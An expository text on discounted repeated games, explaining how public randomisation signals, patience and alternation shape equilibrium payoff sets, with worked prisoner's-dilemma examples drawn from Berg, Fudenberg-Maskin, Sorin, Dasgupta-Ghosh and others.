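At δ = 1/2, a round of mutual defection halves every payoff that follows it, so the scattered set of equilibrium payoffs contains a half-size copy of itself, which contains a quarter-size copy, and so on down to (0, 0). More generally, in any repeated game with pure strategies, playing a profile a today turns continuation payoffs w into (1−δ)u(a) + δw, which shrinks part of the equilibrium set by the factor δ and moves it towards u(a). The equilibrium set is made up of these smaller copies of its parts.

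Berg and Kitti (2012), in *Equilibrium Paths in Discounted Supergames*, use this structure to measure how densely the payoffs fill the plane. They show that all equilibrium paths are made up of certain fragments. When there are finitely many fragments, they draw a graph that generates every path. If the number of paths of length k grows roughly like ρᵏ, they estimate the Hausdorff dimension s of the payoff set from ρδˢ = 1. A countable set of points has dimension 0, a line 1 and a filled area 2, while fractals can have dimensions in between.

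Their clearest example is a game with three actions per player and three pure Nash equilibria, which pay (0, 0), about (0.27, 1) and about (1, 0.27). Every other action profile pays −1 to both players. At δ = 1/2, the equilibrium paths are all the sequences of the three Nash equilibria, so the number of paths triples each period. Each equilibrium payoff lies halfway between one of the three Nash payoffs and an equilibrium payoff. Together, these payoffs form the Sierpinski triangle, which is what remains after removing the middle quarter of a triangle, then the middle quarter of each remaining triangle, and so on without end. Its dimension is log 3 / log 2, about 1.585, and its area is zero.

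More patient players can fill the triangle without using any new paths. The copies shrink less when δ is higher, and above δ = 2/3 they overlap enough to leave no holes. With a public signal, the players don't need to be patient, because one draw among the three Nash equilibria can give any point of the triangle at any δ.

In the prisoner's dilemma, patience also adds new paths. Berg and Kitti study the version with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0. At δ = 1/2, players who are cooperating can defect together for one round only if they then cooperate forever, and the payoff set has dimension 0. At δ = 0.51, four rounds of cooperation afterward are enough, so the players can repeat the interruption at times they choose. The number of paths then grows by about 32% per period, and the dimension is about 0.42. At δ = 0.58, the dimension is about 1.37 and the graph has over a hundred nodes. A public signal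 would give the players every feasible payoff above their security levels from δ = 1/3 on, where the corners of that region become equilibria.

Berg (2018), in *Computing all the mixed-strategy equilibria in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, compares pure strategies, private randomisation and a public signal in a dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3.5 instead of 3. Pure strategies reach the whole region only when δ is at least 8/13 (about 0.62), but with a public signal 2/7 (about 0.29) is enough. At δ = 0.4, the region has an area of about 7.14 and private randomisation covers 6.83 of it, while the pure-strategy payoffs are still scattered points. The signal therefore adds a lot for players who would otherwise use pure strategies, but much less for those who can already randomise. Below 2/7 the comparison changes, because the lone cooperator's reward is no longer available and the signal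 can only average mutual cooperation with mutual defection.

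## An impatient prisoner's dilemma: the signal makes new payoffs credible

In the last game, one draw before the first period was enough, because every new payoff was an average of equilibria that the players already had. Less patient players can sometimes use a signal to reach a payoff outside all those averages. An example from Prokopovych and Smith shows how:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
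| **Player 1: C** | 1, 1 | −0.4, 2 |
| **Player 1: D** | 2, −0.4 | 0, 0 |

The only change is that a player who cooperates alone gets −0.4 instead of −1. Defecting therefore raises a player's payoff by 1 if the other cooperates, but by only 0.4 if the other defects. Each player's security level is still 0, and permanent defection is still the worst punishment.

### Impatient players can only take turns

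A player will cooperate only if her continuation payoff w makes up for what she gives up today. This requires δw ≥ 1 − δ if the other player also cooperates, but only δw ≥ 0.4(1 − δ) if the other player defects.

As in the earlier dilemmas, mutual cooperation is impossible when δ is below 1/2, with or without a signal, because each player would need to expect more than 1 from tomorrow on. Without (C, C), the two players' payoffs add up to at most 1.6, the total when exactly one of them cooperates.

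At δ = 0.2, a lone cooperator needs a continuation payoff of 0.4 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.6. She must get everything there is from tomorrow on, and the other player must get 0. Strict alternation between (D, C) and (C, D) has exactly this effect. If player 1 defects first, the average payoffs are

(2 − 0.4δ)/(1+δ) for player 1 and (2δ − 0.4)/(1+δ) for player 2,

which are 1.6 and 0 at δ = 0.2. If player 2 defects first, the payoffs are (0, 1.6). Below δ = 0.2 a lone cooperator would need more than 1.6, so permanent defection is the only equilibrium.

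A draw before the first period can then select (1.6, 0), (0, 1.6) or permanent defection with any probabilities, so the players can reach every point of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1.6, 0) and (0, 1.6). No other payoffs are possible, because neither player's payoff can be negative and the two cannot add up to more than 1.6. At δ = 0.2, the signal is needed only to average these three outcomes.

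### A little more patience removes a payoff

At δ = 0.3, a lone cooperator needs a continuation payoff of only 0.4 × 0.7/0.3, or about 0.933. The players still have to alternate if they use pure strategies and have no signal.

Suppose player 2 has just cooperated alone and must now get at least 0.933. If both players defect in the next period, she gets 0 in that period and needs about 3.11 afterward. If she cooperates alone again, she needs about 4.04. Neither is possible, because no equilibrium gives anyone more than 1.6. So player 1 must cooperate next while player 2 defects. Player 1 is then the lone cooperator, and the same argument applies to him.

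Once the players start taking turns, they can therefore never stop or pause. The only other thing they can do is defect together for some rounds first, and each such round multiplies both payoffs by 0.3. Player 1's best pure-strategy payoffs come from alternating from the first round, which gives about (1.446, 0.154), and player 2's best are the mirror image. The payoff (1.6, 0), which the players could reach at δ = 0.2, is no longer an equilibrium payoff.

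Alternation now gives the lone cooperator too much. She needs 0.933 from tomorrow on and gets 1.446. The excess of about 0.513, discounted by a factor of 0.3, is worth 0.154 today, exactly the amount by which her payoff exceeds her security level. Since the two payoffs add up to 1.6, the other player loses the same amount.

| δ | Continuation payoff a lone cooperator needs | What alternation gives her | Her payoff including today |
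|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.52 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.933 | 1.446 | 0.154 |
| 0.35 | 0.743 | 1.378 | 0.222 |

Without a signal, the players cannot achieve (1.6, 0) until δ reaches about 0.447, the square root of 0.2. At that value, two rounds of discounting equal one round at δ = 0.2, so the players can take turns in blocks of two rounds.

No other path works at a lower δ. To get exactly 0 overall, player 2 must get 0.4(1−δ)/δ from the second period on. If she defects alone in that period, she gets at least 2(1−δ), which exceeds this when δ is above 0.2. If both players defect, their payoffs no longer add up to 1.6. The remaining option is for her to cooperate alone again, but then she would need more than 1.6 from the third period on unless δ is at least 0.447.

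### One draw after the first round

With a signal, the players can give the lone cooperator exactly what she needs. Suppose they aim for (1.6, 0) at δ = 0.3, and start with player 1 defecting while player 2 cooperates. Their continuation payoffs x and y must satisfy

0.7 × 2 + 0.3x = 1.6 and 0.7 × (−0.4) + 0.3y = 0.

So x is about 0.667 and y about 0.933. No pure-strategy equilibrium gives this pair, but it lies on the line between (1.6, 0) and (0, 1.6), so the players use a draw before the second period to decide which of them to favour next. They start again with player 1 favoured with probability 5/12 (about 0.417) and exchange roles with probability 7/12 (about 0.583). They draw again in the same way before every later period.

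Player 2 is willing to cooperate in the first period. She loses 0.28 in weighted payoff today, but her expected continuation payoff is worth 0.3 × 0.933 = 0.28, so she expects 0 in total. Defecting would also give her 0, both today and in every later period. If the next draw is unlucky and she has to cooperate alone again, she again expects 0 whether she obeys or defects, so she is still willing to obey. Player 1 has no reason to deviate in the first period because he is already making his best reply.

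The draw selects between the same two payoffs that the players are trying to support. This circularity is harmless because the payoffs form a self-generating set once the players can promise averages of them.

The players could also use a single draw. After one round of (D, C), they draw and then alternate strictly forever, with player 2 defecting first with probability 0.603 and player 1 with probability 0.397. Their expected continuation payoffs are again about 0.667 and 0.933, so the total is again (1.6, 0). After the draw, they follow an ordinary pure-strategy equilibrium.

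The timing of the draw matters because a draw before the first period can only average equilibrium payoffs that exist without it, so it cannot give player 1 more than 1.446. If the players draw after the first period instead, player 2 decides whether to cooperate while she still expects an average of two rewards, 1.446 and 0.154. That average is enough for her to cooperate, although a certain reward of 0.154 would not be.

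With the corners (1.6, 0) and (0, 1.6) available, the players can use a further draw before the first period to reach the whole triangle again:

| What the players can use | Area of the payoff set at δ = 0.2 | Area at δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure strategies | 0 | 0 |
| Pure strategies and one draw before the first period | 1.28 | 1.03 |
| Pure strategies and a draw before every period | 1.28 | 1.28 |

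At δ = 0.3, averaging the pure-strategy equilibrium payoffs leaves out about a fifth of the triangle, in two thin strips along its sides. These strips contain the most unequal payoffs, where one player gets close to her security level and the other gets most of the rest.

Payoffs are confined to the triangle only if the players choose pure actions after each draw. When δ is close to 1/2, players who also randomise privately can reach payoffs outside it. A player who isn't sure whether the other will cooperate gives up less than 1 on average by cooperating, so (C, C) can sometimes occur.

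### The operator with a public signal

The same change applies to any repeated game. Without a signal, the operator φ takes continuation payoffs only from a given set E. With a signal, the players can also promise any weighted average of the vectors in E, so continuation payoffs can come from the set of all such averages, the convex hull co E. The set φ(co E) then contains the payoffs that the players can support after today's draw. Before the draw, they can expect any weighted average of these payoffs.

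The public signal enlarges the set of continuation payoffs, which makes today's incentive conditions easier to satisfy. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is the signal's only effect, because permanent defection already holds each player to her security level. In other games, the signal can also make the worst punishment harsher.

The public signal does not immediately lower a player's worst payoff. Her lowest payoff in co E is the same as in E, because an average cannot be lower than every payoff that goes into it. But having more continuation payoffs available may let the players support a harsher punishment than they could before. The threat of this punishment then relaxes the incentive conditions again.

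The game with actions A, B and C from Ray's notes shows this second effect. In it, (A, A) pays each player 4, (B, B) pays 2 and (C, C) pays 0. A player can get 3 by deviating from (B, B) and 1 by deviating from (C, C), and her security level is 1. At δ = 0.3, her worst punishment starts with (C, C). To bring its value down to exactly 1, the players would have to give her 1/0.3, or about 3.33, from the next period on.

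They cannot do this without a signal. They have to play (A, A) in the next period, because no path that starts with (B, B) or (C, C) is worth as much as 3.33. The lowest payoff they can then support comes from alternating between (A, A) and (B, B), which is worth about 3.54. The punishment is therefore worth 0.3 × 3.54, or about 1.06.

With a signal, the players can play (C, C) and then use a random draw to choose what follows. With probability 7/9 they play (A, A) forever, and with probability 2/9 they repeat the punishment. The expected continuation payoff is 4 × 7/9 + 1 × 2/9, which is 10/3, so the punishment is worth exactly 1. A player who refused to play C would get 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1, which is also 1. The draw in the three-output duopoly worked the same way to hold a punished firm to exactly 0.

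The gain is small here, but it affects the rest of the game. To play (B, B) for one period, a player needs a continuation payoff at least 7/3 above her punishment payoff. Lowering the punishment payoff from 1.06 to 1 therefore lowers the required continuation payoff from about 3.39 to 3.33.

### Why more patience never shrinks the payoff set

The loss of (1.6, 0) between δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.3 cannot happen when the players have a signal. For any stage game, let V be the set of equilibrium payoffs with a signal at discount factor δ. Every payoff in V is still an equilibrium payoff with a signal at any higher discount factor δ′.

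Take a payoff v that the players support at δ after today's draw. For every outcome of today's play, including deviations, the equilibrium specifies a continuation payoff w from V. At the higher discount factor, the players replace each w with a mixture of w and the target v:

w′ = λw + (1−λ)v, where λ = δ(1−δ′)/[δ′(1−δ)].

Since δ′ is higher than δ, λ lies between 0 and 1. Both w and v belong to V, which is convex, so w′ belongs to V too.

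Now compare total payoffs. If today's play gives u, the total at δ′ is (1−δ′)u + δ′w′. Substituting for w′ turns this into

κ[(1−δ)u + δw] + (1−κ)v, where κ = (1−δ′)/(1−δ).

The expression in square brackets is the total payoff from the same outcome at δ. Each new total is therefore a weighted average of the old total and v, with the same weights for every outcome.

If everyone obeys, the old total is v, so the new total is also v. If player i deviates, her old total is at most vᵢ, since otherwise she would have gained by deviating. Her new total is a mixture of that amount and vᵢ, so it is also at most vᵢ, and she still does not gain. The players can thus support v at δ′ with continuation payoffs from V.

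This holds for every v that the players support after a draw at δ, and the other members of V are averages of these. V is therefore self-generating at δ′ when the players have a signal, so all its members are equilibrium payoffs at δ′.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the formula gives the draw from the previous example. At δ = 0.2, the players support v = (1.6, 0) with the continuation payoff w = (0, 1.6). Moving to δ′ = 0.3 gives λ = 0.2 × 0.7/(0.3 × 0.8) = 7/12, so the new continuation payoff is (0, 1.6) with probability 7/12 and (1.6, 0) with probability 5/12. In general, the players exchange roles with probability (1−δ)/(4δ). This probability is 1 at δ = 0.2 and falls towards 1/4 as δ approaches 1/2, because more patient players need a less certain reward.

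Abreu and colleagues proved the result in their 1990 article on imperfect monitoring, where players see only a noisy public outcome of their actions. They did not add a separate signal, but Mailath and colleagues point out that Abreu and colleagues assumed an outcome with a continuous distribution, which in a game with observed actions amounts to assuming a public draw. Without such a draw, the result can fail for patient players as well as impatient ones.

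The proof needs the signal only to make V convex. A set of equilibrium payoffs may be convex without one, for instance because the players randomise privately. Berg and Schoenmakers cover this case too, stating that if the payoff set is convex at some δ, every payoff in it remains an equilibrium payoff at any higher δ.

The proof also requires all players to discount the future in the same way, so that one λ works for everybody. Kim and Morooka (2024), in *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, study overlapping generations of players, who live for a limited time and are then replaced. They find that even with a public signal, greater patience can still reduce what the players can achieve.

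In one of their examples, each player lives for two periods, and in every period one player is young and the other old. The players follow a plan that pays 2 to the young player and 1 to the old one. A young player could get 3 by deviating, but would then get −1 in old age. She obeys if 2 + δ ≥ 3 − δ, which holds when δ is at least 1/2. Her average lifetime payoff is (2+δ)/(1+δ), which is about 1.67 at δ = 1/2 and falls to 1.5 as δ approaches 1.

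The players gain by giving each other the larger payoff in youth, when it counts for more. Greater patience reduces that gain and helps with incentives only up to δ = 1/2, which is why Kim and Morooka find that this intermediate value is best.

### The payoff set as a function of δ

Stahl (1991), in *The graph of prisoners' dilemma supergame payoffs*, worked out how the payoff set depends on the discount factor in a prisoner's dilemma ("supergame" is an older word for a repeated game). Prokopovych and Smith rely on his analysis for the triangle. With pure actions and a signal, the set in their game takes three forms:

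| δ | Corners of the payoff set | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | (0, 0) only | 0 |
| From 0.2 to just below 1/2 | (0, 0), (1.6, 0), (0, 1.6) | 1.28 |
| 1/2 and above | (0, 0), (12/7, 0), (1, 1), (0, 12/7) | 1.71 |

The set stays the same as δ rises from 0.2 towards 1/2, then jumps at δ = 1/2. Both players can then cooperate, which also allows them to give one player more than 1.6. To get (12/7, 0), they play (D, C) once and then make a public draw, after which they cooperate forever with probability 0.4 and otherwise start again. Player 2 expects 0.4 from the second period on, which is just enough to make her willing to play C in the first. From δ = 1/2 up, the players can reach every feasible payoff that gives both at least 0, so raising δ further doesn't enlarge the set.

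In other versions of the dilemma, mutual cooperation becomes possible before one-sided cooperation. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), used Stahl's results to design an experiment around this difference. The two games in the experiment had these payoffs, in points:

| | Both cooperate | Both defect | One defects alone | One cooperates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First game** | 65 each | 35 each | 100 | 10 |
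| **Second game** | 75 each | 45 each | 100 | 10 |

In the first game, a player gains 35 points by defecting against a cooperator and 25 by defecting against a defector. In the second, these gains are reversed. At δ = 1/2, players can therefore sustain one-sided cooperation only in the first game and mutual cooperation only in the second. With a signal, the second game's equilibrium payoffs at this δ lie on a line from (45, 45) to (75, 75). At δ = 3/4, all four outcomes can occur in equilibrium in both games.

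The 390 students played through computers. In half of the sessions, a four-sided die rolled after each round decided whether the game continued, and the chance of continuing served as the discount factor. In the other half, for comparison, every game had a fixed number of rounds that the players knew in advance. When the chance of continuing was 1/2, experienced pairs both cooperated in about 19% of rounds in the second game but only 3% in the first. The theory does less well on one-sided cooperation, which occurred in about 29% of rounds in the first game and 26% in the second, a difference that is not statistically significant.

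Dal Bó also expected more cooperation at higher continuation probabilities, partly because, with a signal, greater patience never removes an equilibrium. In the sessions with the die, players across the two games cooperated 9% of the time when the game lasted one round, 27% when the chance of continuing was 1/2, and about 38% when it was 3/4.

The experiment provides little evidence about the signal. A screen at the front of the room showed a new random number between 1 and 1,000 every ten seconds, and students were told they could use it to choose their actions. According to Dal Bó, they ignored it. They did not need it for the predicted outcomes, since players of the first game can sustain one-sided cooperation at δ = 1/2 by strict alternation.

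## Patient players: taking turns instead of using a signal

In most games, patient players can take turns instead of using a signal, as in Dal Bó's first game. However, matching the signal's payoffs exactly takes some care.

### The folk theorem with a signal

Fudenberg and Maskin proved their 1986 folk theorem for players who see a public signal. The theorem concerns feasible payoffs that give each player more than her security level, calculated here with the other players allowed to mix. In a two-player game, any such payoffs are the exact average payoffs of some subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever δ is close enough to 1. With three or more players, the same is true if the set of such payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. The three-player game with common payoffs does not meet this condition.

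The proof uses the signal in two ways. While nobody deviates, the players use it to draw an action profile each period, with probabilities that make their expected payoffs equal to the target. After punishing a deviator for a fixed number of periods, they use it to draw a profile in every later period, with probabilities that reward the punishers. Before each draw, a player's expected future payoff is the same as it was a period earlier, so one calculation covers every period.

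Fudenberg and Maskin assumed the signal for convenience. They wrote that without it, players could rotate among action profiles, playing each as often as the signal would have selected it. They expected this to produce the target payoffs only approximately, because discounting gives the periods unequal weights.

### Sorin's lemma

Sorin had already shown that patient players can achieve a feasible target payoff exactly. In their 1991 article, Fudenberg and Maskin give a version of his argument for pure actions. Suppose the target is a weighted average of the payoffs from m action profiles, with weights λ₁, …, λₘ. Discounting gives successive periods the weights 1−δ, (1−δ)δ, (1−δ)δ² and so on. The players need to choose a profile for each period so that the periods in which they play profile k have a total weight of λₖ. They can do this by playing, in each period, the profile that is furthest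 below its target weight.

We can see why this works by numbering the periods from 0. Before period t, the remaining periods have a total weight of δᵗ, so the m shortfalls also add up to δᵗ, and the largest is at least δᵗ/m. Period t has a weight of (1−δ)δᵗ, which is at most δᵗ/m if δ is at least 1 − 1/m. So the players never give a profile more than its target weight, and the shortfalls shrink to zero.

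The bound can be lower when m is large. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, point out that with n players, any feasible payoff vector is a weighted average of the payoffs from at most n + 1 profiles. With two players, a δ of 2/3 is therefore always enough to produce a feasible payoff vector, and 1/2 is enough if the target lies on the line between the payoffs from two profiles.

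Below these bounds, greater patience can make a payoff infeasible, regardless of incentives. Sorin gives a game in which one action profile pays (1, 0), another pays (0, 1), and the other two pay nothing. At δ = 1/8, playing the first profile once and the second forever gives (7/8, 1/8). At δ = 1/4, player 1 gets at most 13/16 if the players switch in the second period and at least 15/16 if they don't, so they can't achieve (7/8, 1/8).

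### From a feasible path to an equilibrium

Sorin's lemma takes no account of incentives. Consider the first prisoner's dilemma of Prokopovych and Smith, in which mutual cooperation pays (1, 1), mutual defection pays (0, 0), and a player who defects alone gets 2 while the other gets −1. Suppose the players want an even split of (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which gives each of them 0.5. Two profiles are involved, so the algorithm works for every δ of at least 1/2. If player 1 defects first, it produces these paths:

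| Round | Lone defector at δ = 0.6 | Player 1's continuation payoff | Lone defector at δ = 0.9 | Player 1's continuation payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | −0.50 | Player 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Player 2 | −0.17 | Player 2 | 0.48 |
| 3 | Player 2 | 0.39 | Player 2 | 0.65 |
| 4 | Player 2 | 1.31 | Player 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Player 1 | 0.86 | Player 2 | 0.66 |

At δ = 0.6, player 1 gets 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 from the first round alone, more than her target of 0.5. To bring her average down to 0.5, her continuation payoff must be (0.5 − 0.8)/0.6 = −0.5. But she can always get her security level of 0 by defecting, so she will not cooperate in the second round and the plan fails.

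At δ = 0.9, the first round gives her 0.2, and her continuation payoff is about 0.33. On this path a player defects alone only when her continuation payoff is at least 0.5, so this payoff never falls below 0.33 afterwards. A lone cooperator is willing to follow the path if her average payoff from that date on is at least 0, and a lone defector is already making her best reply. The path is therefore an equilibrium path at δ = 0.9. The same calculation gives a threshold of 3/4 for δ.

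No other path in pure strategies gives each player 0.5 at δ = 0.6. If both players cooperate in the first round, each has a continuation payoff of 0.17 but needs 0.67 to be deterred from defecting. If both defect first, they can then cooperate for one round, after which every option fails. With a public signal, such as a coin toss before the first round, they could either cooperate forever or defect forever depending on the result, which works whenever δ is at least 1/2.

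Berg reports in *Extremal Pure Strategies and Monotonicity in Repeated Games* that a δ of 3/4 is enough for pure strategies to reach every feasible payoff in this game that gives both players at least 0, including the efficient ones, and that private randomisation does not lower that figure. *Critical discount factor values in discounted supergames* (2018) covers all symmetric two-player games with two actions per player and finds that the required patience is not very high in many of them.

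### Keeping continuation payoffs near the target

The even split is an easy case. Suppose the players of the same dilemma want (1.25, 0.5), which is three parts (1, 1) to one part (2, −1). Sorin's algorithm starts with mutual cooperation, because that profile has the larger weight, and continues with it until (2, −1) makes up at least half of what remains. By then player 2's continuation payoff is 0 or less, but she would cooperate in the round before only if it were positive. At δ = 0.9 she would defect in the sixth round, and a higher δ only delays the defection.

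Fudenberg and Maskin (1991) run the algorithm on payoffs close to the target instead of on the original profiles. They choose several points around the target and produce each approximately with a short cycle of profiles. Here, one cycle could be four rounds of (C, C) followed by one in which player 1 defects alone, and another could be three rounds of (C, C) followed by two in which player 1 defects alone. For very patient players, these cycles are worth about (1.2, 0.6) and (1.4, 0.2). The algorithm then selects the next cycle. At δ = 0.99, player 2's continuation payoff never falls below about 0.38.

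The players can thus keep every continuation payoff within any distance ε of the target, provided δ is close enough to 1. Fudenberg and Maskin replace the draws in their 1986 proof with these sequences. Their folk theorem then holds exactly, without a signal, under the same conditions as before.

Their proof does not show how patient the players must be for a given target. Dasgupta and Ghosh give a method for calculating a sufficient δ. They choose a small set of payoffs around the target and check that, from any point in the set, some action profile keeps the continuation payoffs inside it. Their example is a dilemma in which mutual defection gives (4, 2), mutual cooperation gives (5, 5), and defection by player 1 alone gives (9, 0). The target of (5.7, 4.125) is a weighted average of payoffs, with 82.5% weight on mutual cooperation and 17.5% on defection by player 1 alone.

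The players keep track of the share of mutual cooperation in the remaining play. When the share is above about 0.67, they both cooperate, which lowers it. Otherwise, player 1 defects alone, which raises it. The path begins with three rounds of mutual cooperation, and player 1 defects in the fourth. At δ = 0.731, the share stays between 0.547 and 0.914, and the threat of permanent mutual defection is enough to keep both players on the path.

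Dasgupta and Ghosh also shorten the punishments. In the 1991 proof, a deviator's continuation payoff may drift slightly downward after her punishment ends. A very patient player might then deviate again to return to the start of the sequence, so Fudenberg and Maskin lengthen the punishment as δ rises. Dasgupta and Ghosh instead start the sequence at the deviator's lowest payoff in the chosen set. Her continuation payoff cannot fall below its starting value, so the same punishment length works for every high δ.

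### Punishers who have to mix

When a punisher has to randomise, the players must produce the target payoff exactly. Suppose she must mix between two actions, one of which pays her 1 more than the other today. At δ = 0.9 the difference is worth 0.1, so her continuation payoff must be exactly 1/9 lower after the more profitable action. If the players could produce that payoff only to within 0.01, she might strictly prefer one of the actions and stop mixing. The player she is punishing might then be able to earn more than his security level.

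Fudenberg and Maskin's adjustment depends on what the punisher actually earned. If the punishment lasts N periods and her average payoff during it was r, the players subtract

z = r(1−δᴺ)/δᴺ

from the reward R that she would otherwise get afterwards. (If r is negative, this raises her reward.) Her total is then (1−δᴺ)r + δᴺ(R−z) = δᴺR, whatever she did during the punishment, so she is willing to mix as prescribed.

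The rewards R−z depend on δ. If each payoff needed its own minimum δ, producing a given reward might require a higher δ, which would change the reward and perhaps require a still higher δ. Fudenberg and Maskin avoid this problem by finding one minimum δ that works for all feasible payoffs at least ε above the security levels.

They also correct their earlier claim about approximation, which holds if players can observe each other's randomisation or if they use only pure actions. If players see only the resulting actions, the proof method needs exact continuation payoffs even for an approximate folk theorem.

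Later theorists have used the exact result to remove the signal from their own models. For example, *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2020) introduces a signal to make its construction easier to explain, then cites the 1991 article to show that a sufficiently patient player doesn't need it.

### Gaps that patience does not close

Without a signal, the game in Yamamoto's *The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games* has gaps between its equilibrium payoffs at every δ, and a payoff that players can reach with pure strategies may become unreachable as δ rises. This seems to contradict the 1991 folk theorem, under which patient players can reach any payoff that a signal would make possible.

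The following game is not Yamamoto's, but in pure strategies it has both properties. Player 2 decides whether to offer a prize worth 1, and player 1 decides at the same time whether she would keep it or give it back:

| | Player 2: offer | Player 2: withhold |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: give** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: keep** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both security levels are 0, and (keep, withhold) forever is the worst punishment for both players. Whenever player 2 offers the prize, player 1 can keep it and get at least 0 afterwards, so her average payoff from that date on must be at least 1−δ. If her payoff is strictly between 0 and 1−δ, player 2 must withhold the prize until player 1's continuation payoff has grown to at least 1−δ.

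At δ = 0.8, (0.2, 0.8) is an equilibrium payoff. Player 1 gives the prize back at first and keeps it more often later. Withholding the prize for one round and then following the same path gives (0.16, 0.64). But no pure-strategy equilibrium gives the midpoint, (0.18, 0.72). Player 1 would get less than 0.2, so player 2 would have to withhold the prize today. The continuation payoffs would then have to be (0.225, 0.9), which add up to more than the prize is worth. With a signal, the players can reach the midpoint by tossing a coin between the two equilibria.

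When δ is at least 0.62, the same argument applies to the payoffs halfway between (1−δ, δ) and δ times that pair. When δ is lower, other averages are missing. The gaps shrink as δ rises. Once δ reaches about 0.73, every feasible payoff that gives player 1 at least 1−δ is an equilibrium payoff, so all the gaps lie in the strip where she gets less than 1−δ. They take up 2.8% of the area that players with a signal can reach at δ = 0.8, and 0.6% at δ = 0.9.

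Greater patience also moves the gaps. At δ = 0.8, the players can withhold the prize for five rounds and then follow the path worth (0.2, 0.8), which gives them payoffs of about (0.066, 0.262). At δ = 0.81, they can no longer achieve these payoffs. After five rounds without a prize, player 1's continuation payoff would be 0.188, just short of the 0.19 she needs. After a sixth, the two continuation payoffs would have to add up to 1.16, which is more than is possible. The same thing happens at values of δ arbitrarily close to 1, after a longer wait.

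The path is still an equilibrium path at δ = 0.81, but its payoffs are slightly different. Berg proves that a pure-strategy equilibrium path remains one when δ increases, as long as no player's worst punishment becomes milder. He also constructs a game in which a higher δ makes a punishment milder and eliminates both an equilibrium path and an equilibrium payoff.

The folk theorem is compatible with these gaps because we fix the payoff first and then choose a high enough δ. In the prize game, a payoff that gives player 1 0.01 is available whenever δ is at least 0.99. Non-convexity at every δ means that for each fixed δ, some average of equilibrium payoffs is not itself an equilibrium payoff, and the missing average may differ across values of δ. Fudenberg and Maskin's single minimum δ covers only payoffs at least ε above the security levels, and it may approach 1 as ε shrinks. So gaps can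 remain near the edge of the set however high δ is, even though each payoff inside the set becomes available once δ is high enough.

The gaps in the prize game depend on the players using pure strategies. If player 2 offered the prize with probability 1/2, player 1 could expect only half as much from planning to keep it and would accept a lower average payoff. Yamamoto states his non-convexity result for subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs in general, and assumes pure strategies only for his result on the loss of payoffs.

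Olszewski (1998), in *Perfect folk theorems. Does public randomization matter?*, finds a more serious failure. For one class of two-player games in which player 2 can mix but player 1 cannot, the folk theorem with discounting holds only with a signal. This doesn't contradict Fudenberg and Maskin either, because they assume that every player can mix.

### Players who discount differently

Sorin's lemma also relies on a common δ, so that each period has the same weight for everyone. In *Valuating payoff streams under unequal discount factors*, Salonen and Vartiainen (2008) study which payoffs are feasible when a prize worth 1 goes to either a patient or an impatient player in each period. They leave incentives aside.

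With different discount factors, the players can gain by trading early prizes for later ones. If δ is 0.5 for the impatient player and 0.9 for the patient one, giving the first prize to the impatient player and all the others to the patient one yields average payoffs of 0.5 and 0.9. With a common δ, the two payoffs always add up to 1.

But the feasible payoffs no longer form a solid set. The paths fall into two groups, those on which the impatient player gets the first prize and those on which she doesn't. At a δ of 0.5, her payoff can be the same in both groups only if she wins nothing but the first prize in one and everything except the first prize in the other. The patient player gets 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so no pair of payoffs belongs to both groups. Each group splits again according to who gets the second prize, and so on, until no two points remain connected.

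Salonen and Vartiainen prove that this also happens when the impatient player's δ is slightly above 1/2. They leave open whether it happens when both discount factors are high. But they show that whenever the discount factors differ and the patient player's is at least 1/2, the efficient frontier is discontinuous everywhere, so a tiny change in the payoff the patient player must get can make the impatient player's best payoff jump.

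Dasgupta and Ghosh show that Sorin's lemma can fail however patient both players are. In Sorin's game, the stage-game payoffs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If δ is 0.99 for player 1 and 0.9 for player 2, no path produces the payoffs (0.995, 0.002), even though they are an average of the stage-game payoffs. Missing any of the first 60 rounds would lower player 1's payoff by more than 0.0055 from its maximum of 1, so she must win all of them to get 0.995. The later rounds are worth at most 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.0018, to player 2, which is less than 0.002.

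Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that any payoff in the interior of the set covered by the folk theorem is an equilibrium payoff without a signal once every player's δ is high enough, even if the discount factors differ. How high δ must be depends on the payoff, so the payoff has to be chosen first, as with the gaps in the prize game.

Trading over time can also take equilibrium payoffs outside the stage game's feasible set. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's dilemma, if both players are patient but player 2 is much more so, player 1 can get nearly 9 and player 2 nearly 5.4 in the same equilibrium. Player 1 takes her high payoffs early, but later she must still get at least her security level of 4, which limits player 2 to 5.4. In *Equilibrium Payoffs for Pure Strategies in Repeated Games*, Kitti finds that when the players become more patient at constant but unequal discount rates, the set of pure-strategy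 equilibrium payoffs approaches a convex limit that differs from the set of feasible payoffs above the security levels.

### Players who make their own signal

Players who are too impatient to take turns can make a signal by talking, using what Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler called a jointly controlled lottery. Two players say "heads" or "tails" at the same moment. They play one equilibrium if the words match and another if they don't. As long as one player chooses each word with probability 1/2, the words match with probability 1/2 whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to choose differently.

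The players can produce other probabilities by choosing from a larger set of messages. In the impatient dilemma at δ = 0.3, they had to exchange roles with probability 7/12. Each could name a whole number from 1 to 12. They would add the two numbers, divide by 12, and exchange roles if the remainder was less than 7. They must speak at the same time, because a player who heard the other's number first could choose the result.

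Talk works well for this because it doesn't affect payoffs. If the players communicated through their actions in the game instead, those actions would usually give different payoffs, and the players would have to offset the differences later. This problem does not arise when payoffs do not depend on what happens in any finite number of periods. *Equilibria in Repeated Games with Countably Many Players and Tail-Measurable Payoffs* (2021) uses jointly controlled lotteries in such games to show that the players can reach averages of certain payoffs.

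Dasgupta and Ghosh warn that, for firms, the conversation could violate antitrust rules against communication between competitors. The firms also cannot always settle everything in one meeting before play begins. In the impatient dilemma, for instance, the draw has to come after the first round.

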